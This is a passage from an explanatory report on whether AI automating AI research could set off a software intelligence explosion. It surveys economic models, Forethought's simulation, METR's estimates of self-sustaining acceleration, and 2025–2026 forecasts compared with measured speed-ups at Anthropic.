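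Ho and Whitfill also doubt the equation because economists developed it for whole economies. The number of researchers in an economy grows by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than AI labour could. Like Trammell, they object that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It also represents increases in the number of AI researchers better than increases in their ability, which matters because even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little.

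Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that the debate needs experiments more than further modelling. Besides assigning compute budgets at random, they propose measuring how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. An experimenter could train old and new algorithms on the same data, a comparison that past results don't provide. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion driven by software less likely. They also want to test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still help in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did for some older methods. For the largest models, this test needs as much computing power as a leading company's main training run, so very few organisations could do it.

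### Simulating an explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It starts from the thought experiment described earlier, in which a company replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times faster. The simulation runs many times with different values for three uncertain numbers:

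- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- The value of r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limit, and r falls steadily to zero along the way.

The simulation keeps the number of chips constant and assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety. It also assumes that software and computing power each supplied half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

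The last column of the table shows how much the feedback loop contributes to the results by giving the chance of each outcome if software progress stayed at its initial faster pace. For example, three years of progress in one year would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6.

| Outcome | Forethought's simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within a year | 60% | 60% |
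| 10 years within a year | 20% | 17% |
| 3 years within four months | 40% | 21% |
| 10 years within four months | 10% | 0% |

The feedback loop hardly changes the odds over a full year, apparently because the runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows down, though the loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes. The 60% figure therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, which is uncertain. Forethought based its estimate of that speed-up partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

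Forethought thinks such progress could plausibly be more than 10 times faster over a year than in recent years, but not 30 times faster without a fundamentally new approach to AI. It calls the model a rough calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

Training time could also slow the loop, since a new model can't help with research until it is trained. Forethought's earlier paper suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable. Shortening runs would be harder with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where each attempt takes hours or days no matter how efficient the algorithm is.

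### Is the loop already strong enough?

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others use it only for a process without humans. Whitfill and Cunningham, summarizing their 2026 paper for METR (2026), say they and their co-authors avoided the term for this reason. They instead ask whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of people and chips stops growing.

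Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score on which Anthropic based its own index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so multiplying effort by some factor eventually multiplies efficiency by the same factor. A 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points increase research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

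They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The true figure is probably lower still, because the staff's estimate is likely too high and because research also needs compute, which doesn't increase just because researchers are more productive.

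However, the 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows the threshold at different rates of improvement, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
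| 10-fold | 7% |

At 10-fold a year, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster during the period that estimate is based on, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect each additional index point to bring larger gains than before. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Productivity estimates from Anthropic staff don't yet show larger gains per point. The estimate rose from 4 in April 2026 to 12 in October. If scores rose by 29 points a year, as dprkay read from METR's chart, the estimate tripled over about 15 points, a gain of 8% per point. Both estimates came from informal surveys,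 and Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale as Epoch AI's.

Progress can also be fast without a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing whether improvements build on one another. The loop could also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

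Even if AI research began to speed itself up, the acceleration might not last. If two processes each use half of a training run's computing power and AI can improve only one of them, the run can become at most twice as efficient under Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations because AI will probably help most with tasks that are easy to check. Training data could also become scarce, and opposition to data centres could slow the supply of chips. Local protests stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

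Other feedback loops could offset some of these limits. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips and data for the next generation. In METR's summary, Whitfill and Cunningham write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What experts disagree about

The equation with r assumes that AI does all the research. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants doubted that this would happen. If people remain essential, research labour can't grow in proportion to A, and even a high r doesn't produce an explosion. Others accepted that AI might automate more and more of the work but thought its abilities could level off, which corresponds to an r below one.

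The participants often interpreted the same fact in opposite ways. For example, leading models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that a better version would soon fix it. Despite such disagreements, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing for it.

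They also disagreed about what an explosion in AI research would mean for other fields. Some thought an AI system able to do all AI research would also be good at most other work. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or long series of experiments, in each new field. In that case, AI could improve very quickly inside a company before it changed much outside it.

Toner and colleagues suggest evidence that companies could publish, such as the share of compute that goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. This would indicate how far managers trust the AI's research taste. They also suggest reporting whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If so, people may remain central to the research even as it speeds up.

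### Forecasts and what happened

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a leading company whose algorithms in early 2026 improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and in January 2027 three times as fast. According to Forethought, the scenario's supporting research estimated a 5-fold speed-up once AI could match the best human programmers, and a 417-fold speed-up with a superhuman AI researcher.

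The early predictions look reasonable so far. Cotra estimated that if AI caused most of the acceleration METR found, then by October 2026 AI had made Anthropic's algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the scenario. However, the 417-fold figure depends on AI with much better research taste than agents had shown by late 2026, so even accurate early predictions are little evidence for it.

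According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted a much smaller speed-up for 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2, and 1.3 was near the bottom of the range its team considered plausible. Part of the gap may come from causes other than AI. But if AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, so the research speed-up from AI would still be 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Greenblatt's forecast fits Google DeepMind better, which found no significant speed-up.

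Greenblatt's forecast fit what he saw early in the year. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that AI made research engineering 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by April. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also preferred an estimate of 1.6 times to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If compute and labour have equal weights and algorithms supply half of all progress, making researchers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only about 13%. Greenblatt seems to have underestimated how quickly the effect would grow.

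Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replied that researchers working 40 times faster would do much more than double the pace. The size of the effect depends on how much weight compute is given. With half the weight on compute, a 40-fold gain makes overall progress 3.7 times as fast, and with two thirds, 2.2 times. By October, METR had found that the pace had doubled, while Anthropic's staff reported only a 12-fold productivity gain. This favours Greenblatt's view if the staff's estimate is roughly right.

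Other forecasters also raised their expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* dropped an earlier forecast that progress would be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, and predicted that it would be faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that her 14 January forecasts for AI's software engineering abilities in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

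Forecasts for later years still differ widely. In a pilot study by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. A model by Kwa, listed among METR's *Notes*, predicted in February that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

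After METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, simply extrapolating the trend would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. If the acceleration didn't compound and AI progress stayed at twice its old pace, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress, compared with about 20 if the pace kept doubling every year.
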